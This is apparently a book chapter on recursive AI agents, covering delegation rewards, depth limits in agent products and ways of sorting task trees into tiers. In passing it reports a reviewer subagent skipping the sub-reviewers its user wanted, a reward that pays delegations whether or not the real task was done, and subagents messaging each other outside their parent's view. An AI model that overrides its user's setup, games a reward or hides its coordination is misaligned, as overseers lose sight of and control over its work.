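RAO's bonus depends on whether the children succeeded, regardless of whether their tasks were worth doing. Suppose the payment agent starts three subagents to collect the contract terms, write the new client and translate the shop's help page. All three succeed, but no agent moves the orders to the new provider. The parent has failed but still receives the full bonus, which is 0.4 when λ = 0.4. It would receive the same bonus for any other set of subtasks that its children completed.

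Lyu, Li and colleagues make this objection in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) and propose a separate reward for choosing subtasks. In their method, SERA, this reward is based on the number of leaves in the finished tree, which are the agents that started no others. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation gets a reward equal to the fraction of all leaves that lie below it. If the task fails, no delegation gets a reward, so the agent with the translated help page would get nothing for its choice of subtasks.

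If every split in the payment tree had gone to a subagent and the run had succeeded, the tree would have had eight leaves. Delegating the payment code (B) would have earned 5/8, switching the orders (C) 2/8, and collecting the terms (A) 1/8.

This reward measures how much of the tree a delegation contains, which does not show that the split was a good one. If the refund test had passed at once, the tree would have had six leaves, three of them under B, and delegating B would have earned only 1/2. The failed test created extra work under B and so raised the reward for delegating B. An agent that handed its entire task to a single child would earn the maximum, because all the leaves would lie below that child. Lyu and colleagues recognise part of the problem and suggest weighting leaves by importance.

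SERA also changes how agents judge completed subtasks. Before a child starts, its parent writes a short list of weighted criteria for success. When the child finishes, another copy of the model scores its work against these criteria. An outside check is needed only while the model learns to write criteria that rank real successes above failures.

Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with a depth limit of 3 on the crafting game and on TextWorld-Sync, in which several agents cook in one kitchen and may need the same knife or stove.

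| Training | Crafting | Shared kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent (the better method for each task) | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| SERA without the leaf reward | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| SERA | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The leaf reward made no real difference in crafting, where subtasks rarely interfere. In the kitchen, it raised success on the hardest tasks from 5.4% to 22.9%, but success on medium tasks fell from 92.6% to 85.0%. Adding the leaf reward to RAO without the written criteria didn't help on either benchmark. So the evidence that choosing subtasks needs its own reward is limited to tightly coordinated work, and it comes from one small model in two simulated worlds.

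### Tasks that are hard to divide

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to identify which tasks are suitable to delegate. They draw a finished run as a graph, with an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if the later step would have gone worse without the earlier one's result. A *bridge* is an arrow whose removal splits the graph in two. At a bridge, a second agent can take over after receiving just one result.

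Dividing the work there reduces rereading, because an agent normally rereads all its earlier steps each time it acts. A run of 100 equally long steps requires 4,950 rereadings (99 + 98 + … + 0), while two agents with 50 steps each need 1,225 apiece. If the second agent also rereads one result from the first at every step, that adds 50, for a total of 2,500. Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never increases the amount of rereading, provided the whole run is known. But during the run, an agent has to guess where the bridges will be.

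In the main experiments, every multi-agent method had a depth limit of 1 and at most four agents, counting the parent. SAIGE is Yuan and colleagues' own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. TDAG is an earlier method that splits the task and creates an agent for each part. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Benchmark | Single agent | TDAG | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
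| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 76.7 | 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (building a software project) | 48.7 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday office tasks) | 53.6 | 59.9 | 71.8 |

The pattern was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna. Subagents helped with research and everyday tasks but helped little or not at all with coding, where steps often depend on much earlier results. In one task, the agents had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. The subagent building the program didn't have the processor's memory layout. It kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while another subagent kept rebuilding and testing the result.

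Yuan and colleagues then raised the depth limit for SAIGE on the two benchmarks where subagents had helped. With four agents, the research score fell from 55.2 at a limit of 1 to 54.9 at 2 and 52.2 at 3. The score for everyday tasks fell more sharply, from 71.8 to 66.4 and then 63.2.

The cap on agents makes these results hard to interpret. Four agents can reach depth 3 only if they form a single chain, which leaves no room for dividing work among several children. Scores also fell with a cap of six, from 64.0 to 56.8 on everyday tasks, so the cap probably doesn't fully explain the drop. However, six agents still make only a small tree. If Gandhi and colleagues kept their limit of 25 steps per agent during testing, their average of 694 steps on the longest recipes required at least 28 agents.

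### Depth compared with success and cost

The table summarizes these experiments. Gandhi and colleagues didn't test the same trained agent under different limits, so for their work the last two columns compare a recursive agent with a single one.

| Experiment | Depth limit | Depth reached | Effect on success | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, OOLONG-Pairs | 0 to 3 | not reported | 43.9 → 76.0 | $0.69 → $0.39 per question |
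| Zhang and colleagues, other tasks (GPT-5) | 0 to 3 | not reported | beyond limit 1, at most 4 points higher | no clear trend |
| Wang | 1 and 2 | not reported | lower at 2 in three cases, equal in one | DeepSeek on S-NIAH: 3.9 times as long at 2 |
| Gandhi and colleagues, crafting | 6 in training, 12 in testing | up to 10 | 73% → 96% | twice the steps, about half the time |
| Gandhi and colleagues, Oolong-Real | 2 | nearly always 1 | 0.203 → 0.320 | 14 times as long |
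| Gandhi and colleagues, DeepDive | 4 | average 2.9 or 4 | 24% → 40% | 18 times as long |
| Lumer and colleagues | 3 | not reported | not tested | not tested |
| Lyu and colleagues | 3 | not reported | not tested | not tested |
| Yuan and colleagues, research, four agents | 1 to 3 | not reported | 55.2 → 52.2 | 9% more input tokens |
| Yuan and colleagues, everyday tasks, four agents | 1 to 3 | not reported | 71.8 → 63.2 | 47% more input tokens |

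Task type explains much of the disagreement. Depth helped most in crafting and in comparing pairs of entries, where the work divides into many similar parts. It didn't help with finding a single phrase, because that task has no parts to divide. Work on long documents that can be split once seems to require one level of subagents and rarely more.

The two experiments on research are harder to reconcile, because recursion with a limit of 4 helped on DeepDive, while raising the limit above 1 hurt on Deep Research Bench II. The results may still be consistent, since the DeepDive comparison was with an agent that had no subagents, and a limit of 1 might have worked just as well there.

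Training is another likely reason the results differ. Lyu and colleagues found that letting an untrained Qwen3-4B start subagents raised its success by 3 to 4 points, far less than training it with RAO did. Wang found that depth did harm, as did Yuan and colleagues, and both studies used models without special training in recursion. A model's strength matters too, since Kimi K2 could already read Wang's documents well and lost 27 points when it had to work through subagents.

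The budget affects cost as well as success. A deeper tree can cost less if a cheaper model does the work at the lower levels, as in Recursive Language Models, or if each agent has less to reread. On the longest recipes, Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agent processed 1.2 million tokens and the single agent processed 8.6 million, although nearly all of the single agent's tokens were reread text, which providers usually charge less for. On DeepDive, where the single agent's searches were short, the recursive agent used 28 times as many tokens.

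### Why a depth limit is not a natural number of levels

None of these limits shows that agents' work naturally has three levels, or any other number. A limit of 3 stops every tree at depth 3, even if the task needs more. On DeepDive, the questions that only the recursive agent solved had trees that reached the limit, so their average depth of 4 reflects the limit Gandhi and colleagues chose as much as the questions themselves.

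The depth that agents reach is more informative when it is below the limit. On Oolong-Real, agents could use two levels of subagents but almost always used one. That result may not hold for other document lengths or context windows. With much longer documents, a subagent might have to divide its own chunk again.

On the crafting game, Gandhi and colleagues' agents reached depths of up to 10 and solved 88% of the hard recipes. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, agents limited to a depth of 3 solved 70% of the hard recipes after RAO training and 79% after SERA training. The agents had different step limits and contexts, so the gap in success may have little to do with depth. If "hard" means the same 7 to 9 stages in both papers, most of these recipes can be crafted with three levels of subagents or with many more, depending on how much each agent does itself.

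## Depth limits in deployed agent products

Researchers can pick a depth limit to suit an experiment, but a company that sells an agent has to pick one without knowing what tasks its customers will bring. Four products have documented depth rules: Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Codex (OpenAI's), Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and OpenClaw (an open-source assistant that people run themselves and message through chat apps). In the limits below, the agent the user talks to is at depth 0, so a limit of 1 lets it start subagents that can't start any of their own.

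### Defaults that keep changing

Anthropic has changed Claude Code's default limit on subagent nesting three times. Until June 2026, a subagent couldn't start another. In its notes on the releases of 8 to 12 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that subagents could now start others, in chains of up to five. It said the cap was there "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". According to rickhigh's *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*, the main agent didn't count towards the five. At first, the cap didn't apply to subagents whose parent waited for them, and a subagent that resumed after a break lost its recorded depth. Anthropic later fixed both faults.

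In July, Anthropic told Claude to delegate less. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026) describes new instructions to keep small subtasks in the main conversation and not to treat a request for thorough work as a reason to start several agents. Two days later, on 21 July, Anthropic turned subagent nesting off by default, added a setting to turn it back on, and capped concurrent subagents at 20. The release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, explains the cap ("so one message can't fan out unbounded background agents") but not the change to nesting.

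By late November, Anthropic had turned nesting on again, with a default limit of three layers below the main conversation. The default had gone from 1 to 5, back to 1 and then to 3 in about six months. The natural depth of programming tasks can't have changed that often. The current limit of three doesn't match the three driving tiers either, because the main agent is a fourth layer.

OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026. The depth limit was hard-coded until a code change, *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)*, made it a setting with a minimum of 1. The May version of OpenAI's *Subagents* defines this setting as the nesting depth of spawned agents, counting the first session as 0. Vaughan (2026) reports a default of 1 as of July, with up to six agent threads open at once.

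Vaughan thinks this default is conservative, given the results Lumer and colleagues got with a limit of 3, although they never compared different limits.

By early September, the depth setting had disappeared from OpenAI's published list of subagent settings. The list still had a cap on concurrent threads, excluding the main thread. It is unclear whether Codex now has a fixed depth limit or none at all.

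Cursor has let subagents start their own subagents since version 2.5. According to Cursor's *Subagents*, the main agent can launch subagents and these can launch their own, but that second layer can't launch any, so the depth limit is 2. In Microsoft's VS Code, a subagent can't start others unless the user changes a setting, according to GitHub's *Agents and Subagents*.

| Product | When | Default depth limit | Agents that may start others |
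|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | before June 2026 | 1 | main agent |
| Claude Code | June 2026 | 5 | depths 0 to 4 |
| Claude Code | from 21 July 2026 | 1 | main agent |
| Claude Code | late November 2026 | 3 | depths 0 to 2 |
| Codex | July 2026 | 1 | main agent |
| Codex | September 2026 | none listed | unclear |
| OpenClaw | October 2026 | 5 | depths 0 to 4 |
| Cursor | late November 2026 | 2 | depths 0 and 1 |

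### Why the makers use subagents and limit them

The products' makers mostly recommend subagents as a way to save context. Anthropic suggests using one when a side task would fill the main conversation with search results or logs that nobody will need again, because the subagent returns only a summary. OpenAI says that without subagents, intermediate output can obscure useful information, and a model's performance can decline as less relevant detail fills the conversation.

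These are reasons to have one layer of subagents. Anthropic's example of a second layer is a reviewer that starts a separate agent to verify each of its findings. These subtasks are independent and can run in parallel, and delegation helped most with subtasks of this kind in the experiments.

The main reason to limit subagents is cost. Each one fills its own context, and Cursor estimates that five running in parallel use about five times as many tokens as a single agent. OpenAI also says that agents editing the same code at once can interfere with each other, and recommends starting with tasks that mostly involve reading.

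None of the four makers bases its limit on a claim about how work divides. "Runaway" trees would be a problem however many layers a task naturally had. An owner worried about cost can also limit it directly. Since July, Claude Code has blocked new subagents and halted those running in the background once a session reaches the owner's spending cap.

### OpenClaw's three roles

OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* sets out the most explicit rule. The owner can set the depth limit anywhere from 1 to 5, and the default is 5. An agent's role follows from its depth:

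- The *main agent* is at depth 0 and can always start subagents.
- An *orchestrator* is any subagent above the bottom layer, which means depths 1 to 4 by default. It has tools for starting children, listing them, and reading their status and history.
- A *leaf* is a subagent at the limit. It has none of these tools.

In OpenClaw, "leaf" refers to an agent, not a task, so a leaf can still divide its work into steps as long as it does them all itself.

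Each orchestrator combines its children's results before reporting to its parent, and the main agent gives the final answer to the user. Cancelling an orchestrator also cancels everything below it.

OpenClaw has three roles at every depth limit from 2 to 5, because orchestrators fill all the layers between the top and bottom layers. They fill one layer at a limit of 2 and four at a limit of 5. At a limit of 1 there are no orchestrators, so only two roles remain.

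A subagent's role depends on the settings, not the work. For example, a subagent comparing hotel prices at depth 2 is an orchestrator by default, even if it never starts a child. If the owner lowers the depth limit to 2 while it is working, it loses its tools for starting children and becomes a leaf, though its task hasn't changed.

### How many agents the limits allow

OpenClaw also limits each agent to five active children by default. If every agent above the limit has *b* active children and the depth limit is *d*, the number of active descendants is

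*b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ.

If each agent spawns five subagents, a depth limit of 5 allows 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents in total, while a limit of 2 allows 30.

| Depth limit | Orchestrators | Leaves | Total active descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 125 | 155 |
| 4 | 155 | 625 | 780 |
| 5 | 780 | 3,125 | 3,905 |

In September, OpenClaw listed "global concurrency" among its limits, and a cap on all running agents would have reduced these totals considerably. By late October, it described the cap as applying separately to each agent that starts others. The cap allows each parent to run eight children at once, and a nested orchestrator's children don't count toward the main agent's eight. By default, an agent can have only five active children, so the cap has no effect unless the owner raises that limit above eight.

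OpenClaw's current rules therefore include no cap on total tree size that would lower the maximum of 3,905. The owner can set a time limit for each run, but there is none by default. Restrictions on tools and on which agents may be started also apply. In practice, the owner's budget or the model provider's rate limits would probably stop the tree from growing long before it reached the maximum.

Claude Code limits each session to 20 subagents running at once. That is too few to fill three layers if each agent has three children (3 + 9 + 27 = 39), but enough if each has two (2 + 4 + 8 = 14). This assumes that a parent still counts as running while it waits for its children. The cap doesn't apply in every mode, and there is no limit on how many subagents a session can start, so a long session can use hundreds in successive batches.

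Depth limits and limits on the number of agents prevent different problems. Without a depth limit, an OpenClaw agent could start a child that starts another, and so on forever, without any agent exceeding its limit of five children. In Claude Code, the cap of 20 would eventually stop such a chain even without a depth limit, provided every parent waits for its child. Neither product's depth limit prevents a single agent from starting too many children at once.

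### A limit on agents is not a limit on splitting

When a Claude Code subagent reaches the depth limit, it does the rest of its task itself, including any further splits. In the payment example, suppose every split goes to subagents wherever the product allows it. The longest branch then works out as follows:

| Depth limit | Product with this default | Last agent on the branch | Splits it makes itself |
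|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Codex in July | rewrite the payment code (B) | 4 |
| 2 | Cursor | update the code that calls it (B2) | 3 |
| 3 | Claude Code in November | refunds (B2b) | 2 |
| 5 | OpenClaw | trace the failing call, or correct the rounding | 0 |

The task tree has depth 5 in all four cases, but the depth limit determines how much of it the owner can see by looking at the agents. With a limit of 1, the owner would have to search the history of the agent assigned to rewrite the payment code to find the failing refund test. With a limit of 5, the test would have its own agent, which the owner could find in a list.

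### How deep real runs go

No figures appear to have been published on how deeply agents nest in ordinary use, though the makers could probably collect them. Since May 2026, Claude Code's activity traces have included each agent's identifier and its parent's (Anthropic, 2026), so a company that keeps these traces can reconstruct every tree of agents its staff have run. Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude Code's users often reach the third layer or whether most never go past the first.

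The largest experiment described in individual engineers' accounts took place at Cursor in January 2026. Willison (2026) covered it as it came out, in *16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”*. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Hundreds of agents ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Willison got the browser to run, and it displayed pages legibly but with obvious glitches. Planning at more than one layer can therefore produce a large working program, but we can't tell whether the sub-planners were necessary because there was no comparison with a flatter team.

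In *System Prompt breaking reliable Subagent Spawning*, a March 2026 discussion on Cursor's forum, a user describes wanting a middle layer of reviewers, started by the main agent, each of which was supposed to start four sub-reviewers. Cursor had begun telling subagents not to start other subagents unless the user or parent agent asked. After considering its conflicting instructions, one reviewer decided that sub-reviewers would only repeat what it had already read, and wrote the report alone.

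Cursor's staff suggested having the main agent start all four sub-reviewers directly. The user preferred to keep the hierarchy, because several reviews might run at once and each reviewer merged duplicate findings before reporting. The staff agreed this was a good reason. The middle layer here exists to reduce what the main agent has to read, unlike the middle tier of the driving model, which covers a driver's tactical decisions.

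Other engineers have managed without nesting, or nearly without subagents. Will Larson, who built an agent for his company's internal work, writes in *Building an internal agent* that he often thought he needed subagents and then found an alternative that felt more natural. He eventually added them out of interest and didn't find them particularly important. They became very useful later, in workflows where the programmer had already split up the task and ordinary code handed the model one specific decision at a time.

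Anthropic offers a similar arrangement for large jobs. Since May, Claude has been able to write a script that runs tens to hundreds of agents, but subagents can't start such scripts. A job can therefore use many agents without deep nesting.

### Messages between branches

A tree of agents shows which agent started which, but agents can also communicate outside those parent-child links. In Claude Code, a subagent with the messaging tool can write to any other agent that has a name, and it receives a list of those names when it starts. Two subagents with the same parent can settle a question between themselves, and the parent may learn of it only from their summaries. However, a message from another agent never counts as the user's approval for an action that needs permission.

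## Five rules for sorting a task tree into three tiers

The depth rules in agent products limit how far agents can nest, but they don't sort an agent's tasks into strategic, tactical and operational ones. You could sort tasks by depth, height, position in the tree (root, middle or leaf), duration, or relation to the tasks directly above and below them. The payment-provider tree from the first section has only 14 tasks, so you can try all five rules by hand.

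### Depth, height and position

The depth rule makes the original request strategic, the tasks at depth 1 tactical, and everything deeper operational. The height rule counts up from the leaves, making leaves operational, tasks of height 1 tactical, and higher tasks strategic. The position rule makes the root strategic, the leaves operational, and every planning node in between tactical.

| Task | By depth | By height | By position |
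|---|---|---|---|
| R: replace the payment provider | strategic | strategic | strategic |
| A: collect the old contract's terms | tactical | operational | operational |
| B: rewrite the payment code | tactical | strategic | tactical |
| B1: write the new client | operational | operational | operational |
| B2: update the code that calls it | operational | strategic | tactical |
| B2a: checkout | operational | operational | operational |
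| B2b: refunds | operational | strategic | tactical |
| B2b1: change the refund function | operational | operational | operational |
| B2b2: fix a failing test | operational | tactical | tactical |
| trace the failing call | operational | operational | operational |
| correct the rounding | operational | operational | operational |
| C: switch live orders | tactical | tactical | tactical |
| C1: trial on 1% of orders | operational | operational | operational |
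| C2: move all orders | operational | operational | operational |
| **Strategic / tactical / operational** | **1 / 3 / 10** | **4 / 2 / 8** | **1 / 5 / 8** |

Depth and height give the same tier for 9 of the 14 tasks, but 7 of those are leaves. Of the 6 planning nodes, only R and C get the same tier from both.

Sorting by depth reflects how far a task is from the owner, who is more likely to know about B than about B2b2. But it puts three planning nodes (B2, B2b and B2b2) in the same tier as correcting the rounding. The tiers also depend on where the tree starts. If replacing the provider were part of a larger request to cut the shop's costs, R would become tactical and B operational, even though the work would be the same.

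A task's height reflects how much nested planning lies below it, which is a poor guide to the task's importance. Updating refunds is classed as strategic because a test failed. Switching live orders, which could stop the shop from taking money, is only tactical because its two steps went smoothly. Likewise, the lane change from the earlier task analysis would be operational for the experienced driver but strategic for the learner, whose version is split further. In Michon's model it is tactical for both.

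The position rule keeps planning separate from doing, which the depth rule does not. Its weakness is that the middle tier holds everything from rewriting the payment code to fixing one test.

The repair job from the chapter on planning theory is a more extreme case. After 20 failed tests, its tree has 42 planning nodes in a single chain. The depth rule makes 40 of them operational, the height rule makes 41 strategic, and the position rule makes 41 tactical.

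### Two ways to measure duration

Duration seems a more natural basis for sorting, since driving researchers associate the tiers with time scales. Suppose tasks under 5 minutes are operational, tasks of 5 to 30 minutes are tactical, and longer ones are strategic. These cut-offs and the times below are invented. For a planning node, "own time" is the time the agent spends choosing the subtasks. The last column adds the time for every task under the node in the tree, assuming the agent does one thing at a time.

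| Task | Own time (minutes) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| R: replace the payment provider | 2 | 247 |
| B: rewrite the payment code | 3 | 105 |
| B2: update the code that calls it | 1 | 77 |
| B2b: refunds | 1 | 64 |
| B2b2: fix a failing test | 2 | 55 |
| trace the failing call | 50 | 50 |
| correct the rounding | 3 | 3 |
| C: switch live orders | 4 | 134 |
| C1: trial on 1% of orders | 120 | 120 |
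| A, B1, B2a, B2b1 and C2 | 6, 25, 12, 8 and 10 | the same |

Sorting the tasks by their own time reverses the order. All six planning nodes, including R, are then operational, and the only strategic tasks are tracing the failing call and waiting for the trial to finish. Hollnagel's driving loops have the same oddity, because choosing a destination takes less time than monitoring the drive.

Sorting by total time never puts a subtask in a higher tier than its parent, because a task can't finish before its subtasks do. With these cut-offs, however, eight tasks are strategic, five are tactical, and only the rounding correction is operational. Different cut-offs or a different computer would change these counts. If the agent worked twice as fast, tracing the call would take 25 minutes and become tactical.

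Neither column measures how long a decision matters, which is probably closer to what people mean by "strategic". Correcting the rounding takes three minutes, but it affects every refund until someone changes the code again. The agent's log records when the correction was finished, but not how long its effects last.

### Sorting by relation

The fifth rule doesn't give a task a permanent label. It starts from one planning node and labels that node's surroundings. The task above is strategic, because it supplied the goal. The node itself is tactical, because it chooses how to reach that goal, and its subtasks are operational. Starting from three different nodes gives the following labels:

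| Starting from | Strategic | Tactical | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | B | B2 | B2a, B2b |
| B2b | B2 | B2b | B2b1, B2b2 |
| B2b2 | B2b | B2b2 | trace the call, correct the rounding |

B2b appears once in each column. It is operational to B2 and strategic to B2b2, just as one person can be a daughter to someone and a mother to someone else. The rule also works for R if we count the owner's reason for changing provider as the goal above it.

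The height rule is a simplified version of this one. A task is strategic to another planning node only if it has a planning node directly below it, so its height must be at least 2. If we give each task only the highest label it receives, we therefore get the height rule's four strategic and two tactical tasks. The depth rule instead uses the labels relative to R's immediate subtasks and extends the operational label to everything further down.

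Researchers who design control rooms have used a similar idea, Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy. *The WHY of CSE* (2018) summarises how it works. The level you are looking at is the "what", the level above explains why it is there, and the level below explains how it works. Rasmussen's hierarchy describes the industrial plant and not the operator's tasks, but as in a task tree, the "what", "why" and "how" shift when you look at a different level.

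The abstraction hierarchy, however, has a fixed number of levels. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues that designers should drop the fixed number, and finds from power plant examples that the meaning of the levels is vague. A designer who asks only "why?" and "how?" can add a level wherever the plant needs one.

### Beer's Viable System Model

The best-developed source for the relational rule is the Viable System Model of Stafford Beer, a British management theorist. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) traces the model to 1947, when he began running an experimental army unit of 180 illiterate soldiers. He noticed that his descriptions of individual soldiers seemed to fit the whole unit. He later worked in the steel industry and applied the model on a large scale in Salvador Allende's Chile from 1971 to 1973.

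A *viable* system is one that can exist independently. Beer argues that every such system needs five subsystems, and that the units that do its basic work are viable systems themselves. In his recursion theorem, he states that "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". He insists that each of these systems must replicate the five-subsystem structure exactly.

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe the five as functions that must exist in some form, not as five departments. The table uses invented examples to apply their descriptions to two neighbouring tasks in the payment tree.

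| Function | In B2 (update the calling code) | In B2b (refunds) |
|---|---|---|
| System One: do the work | checkout; refunds | change the refund function; fix the test |
| System Two: stop the units from disrupting each other | keep both from editing the same file | save the change before running the test |
| System Three: regulate the work and allocate resources | divide the budget between them | decide how long to spend on tracing |
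| System Four: watch the outside world and adapt | notice that the provider has changed its interface | notice that the provider rounds differently |
| System Five: hold the purpose | charge every customer correctly | refund exactly what the customer paid |

All of B2b fits inside one entry for B2, where refunds are half of System One. A closer look at that entry shows the same five functions again. Beer compares this to moving a magnifying glass and a spotlight down a series of nested systems.

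The same five functions recur at each level, and the number of levels is open, so the functions are not five tiers. Beer's main diagram shows parts of four levels from a series he extends down to cells and molecules and up to the planet. He also calls the number five arbitrary, because defining the conditions for viability differently might have produced another number.

A task tree matches this only in part. Each task has one parent, whereas Beer's systems can belong to many chains at once. An employee is part of a firm, but also of a family and perhaps a church. The tree also stops at its leaves, and most of its nodes aren't viable in Beer's sense. A task like "Fix a failing test" has no independent existence and ends once the test passes. Beer's idea that the same relations recur at every level still applies.

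The model also helps clarify what "autonomous" means. Fletcher and Khan repeat Beer's argument that a wholly autonomous unit wouldn't belong to the larger system, while a unit with no real autonomy would make the larger system unmanageable. The refund agent has autonomy over the tasks below it but is bound by B2, so it can choose how to correct the rounding but can't decide that refunds no longer matter.

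### Recent uses for AI agents

In *Viable Systems* (2026), the programmer Tim Kellogg applies the model to two agents he built. He counts tool calls as System One, a short list of current priorities as System Three, and a written set of values as System Five. System Two includes the version-control software Git, which merges diverging copies of an agent's memory. Some parts fit two systems. For example, one agent can add jobs to its own work queue, which Kellogg treats as coordination but says could also count as resource allocation.

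Kellogg (2026), in *The Levels of Agentic Coding*, also turns the functions into a scale for programmers who use coding agents. A programmer first hands over the writing of code. Coordination comes next, and the agent has mastered it when it can change a large project for months or years without its earlier work getting in the way. The agent then picks its own tasks from a backlog, watches for signs that it is neglecting something important, and follows a settled policy. Kellogg tells readers to treat the system numbers as names, because the earlier functions already need some policy even though it comes last on the list.

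Kellogg's scale has no top level. Once an agent performs all five functions, the next step is to form a team of two to five agents and start again at coordination, this time for the team. The same agent is then fully autonomous as an individual but a basic working unit in a team that can't yet coordinate itself. Kellogg's evidence is his experience with his own agents, without measurements or a comparison.

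*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) derives a form of supervision for companies with many agents from Beer's recursion. Each team runs the complete oversight loop for its own agents, within limits the company sets, so that the work doesn't pile up in one central office. The framework itself has four fixed layers (single agents, groups of agents, people supervising agents, and whole fleets), so only part of the design is recursive. Its supporting studies cover failures, tools and public deployments, but don't compare supervision by teams with central supervision.

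*Governance by Design* (2026) borrows from the sociologist Talcott Parsons instead of Beer. Parsons divided social action into four functions, each of which is itself a complete system with four functions. The paper uses a grid of sixteen cells, which it places at the third level of Parsons's hierarchy, to design institutions for societies of AI agents. Recursion alone doesn't determine where to stop, and sixteen cells may be as many as anyone can manage.

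It is easy to mistake Beer's functions for tiers and lose his point that each unit in System One has a System Five of its own. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), which proposes a factory-building game as a training ground for agents, describes a viable system as five levels with System One at the bottom. That description is reasonable for one organisation at one scale, but it doesn't show the systems nested inside System One.

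A forum post, *The Viable System Model and Multi Scale Agency*, notes that middle managers can act as basic working units for the people above them. If a boss never meets the staff, she sees their work only through the managers. The owner of the web shop is in this position when she talks only to the main agent, so all 14 tasks look to her like the work of one unit.

### The price of a rule that always fits

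The relational rule fits task trees of any depth because every planning node has subtasks and a source for its goal. No task tree could contradict it. Beer was aware of this kind of problem and quotes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's remark that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain if all you care about is that it takes up space and lasts through time. The rule's good fit is therefore no evidence that agents' work has three natural tiers.

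The relational rule also gives no label for the system as a whole. Under this rule, "This agent works at the tactical tier" is true of the payment agent at six different nodes, and also of an agent that splits one small task once, so a seller who made the claim would have to say which node she meant. The depth, height and position rules would at least let her count the tasks in each tier.

Rating every node separately and combining the results wouldn't solve this, because some risks come from interactions between nodes. Telukunta and colleagues write the risk of a group of agents as the sum of the individual risks, plus a term for each pair of agents that affect each other, plus terms for larger combinations. Suppose one subagent's checkout update rounds half pennies up and another's refund update rounds them down. Each update passes its own tests, but some customers get back a penny less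 than they paid.

Even at a single node, people can disagree about who fills a role. Beer recalls that he took President Allende to be System Five of the Chilean state until Allende told him that System Five was the people. In the payment tree, the goal above R could come from the owner, her accountant, or a bank that is about to close her account. The relational rule can't be used to determine what is strategic to R until we know who sets that goal, and the tree doesn't contain that information.

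### Rating a tree before it exists

A buyer wants to know an agent's rating before using it in her shop. The rating can't be based on height, because height isn't final until the run ends. The table shows the heights after each split on the longest branch of the payment tree, assuming the agent splits tasks only when it reaches them.

| After the agent splits | R | B | B2 | B2b | B2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
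| R | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| B2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| B2b, because the test failed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B2b2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Under the height rule, the refunds task (B2b) starts out operational, becomes tactical when the test fails, and becomes strategic when the agent splits the fix into subtasks. By then the agent has already changed the refund function, so an owner who had asked to approve every strategic task would be consulted too late.

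Position has a milder version of this problem, since B2b looked like a leaf until the test failed. Depth and relation work better during a run, because a task's depth and the task that gave it its goal are both fixed as soon as it appears. None of these rules can sort tasks before the run, because nobody knows yet which tasks will appear.

We can sometimes know a task's maximum height in advance. If someone has written the methods beforehand and they contain no loops, the tier numbering gives this maximum for each task. A depth limit also gives a maximum, since under a limit of 5 a task at depth 2 can't have a height above 3. But a product with that limit has the same maximum for "replace our payment provider" as for "what time does the bank close?", so we can learn very little about the work from it.

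Telukunta and colleagues think the difficulty goes beyond task trees. Ordinary automation follows a fixed sequence, so you can predict what it will do by inspecting the program. An agent's behaviour also depends on its inputs, its memory and the other agents around it. The researchers conclude that certifying an agent's program no longer certifies its behaviour.

A rating can still depend on something the maker decides beforehand. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) grades agents by what they are free to change while running. At the first level, an agent follows a fixed policy. At the second, it can adapt and remember, and at the third, it can also choose among given tools and strategies. A fourth-level agent can rearrange its own workflow, and a fifth-level agent can change its goals. A company can set most of these permissions before the first task arrives, and they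 stay the same whether the refund test passes or fails. So the owner can't tell from the grade whether the agent will make four nested choices on her behalf or forty.

### What a depth limit of 2 does to the example

Suppose the payment agent hands every subtask to a subagent, but the product limits depth to 2. Eight of the 14 tasks then have their own agents: R, A, B, C, B1, B2, C1 and C2. In this smaller tree, the sorting rules agree much better.

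| Rule | Strategic | Tactical | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Height | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Position | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The three rules now agree on seven of the eight tasks. The exception is A, a leaf at depth 1, which the depth rule makes tactical. The rules agree on the rest because a tree of depth 2 has only a root, a middle layer and a bottom layer. The product's settings caused the three tiers, but someone who saw only the list of agents might conclude that the work falls into them naturally.

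B2's tier changes the most. In the full tree it has height 3, so the height rule classifies it as strategic. In the list of agents it is a leaf, so all three rules classify it as operational, even though its agent plans and carries out six further tasks, including the rounding correction that changes how much money customers get back.

The depth count doesn't show any of this. For agent systems, *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* defines recursion depth to exclude tool queries and repeated loops within a single run. B2's agent could trace and fix a hundred failing tests one after another, and the tree would still have depth 2.

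Under this arrangement the owner sees less of the planning, but the planning may be better. *IACT* (2025), a white paper on a commercial agent platform, argues that agents with separate contexts inevitably develop different understandings of the overall task. A single agent responsible for both checkout and refunds is more likely to notice that the two round in opposite directions.

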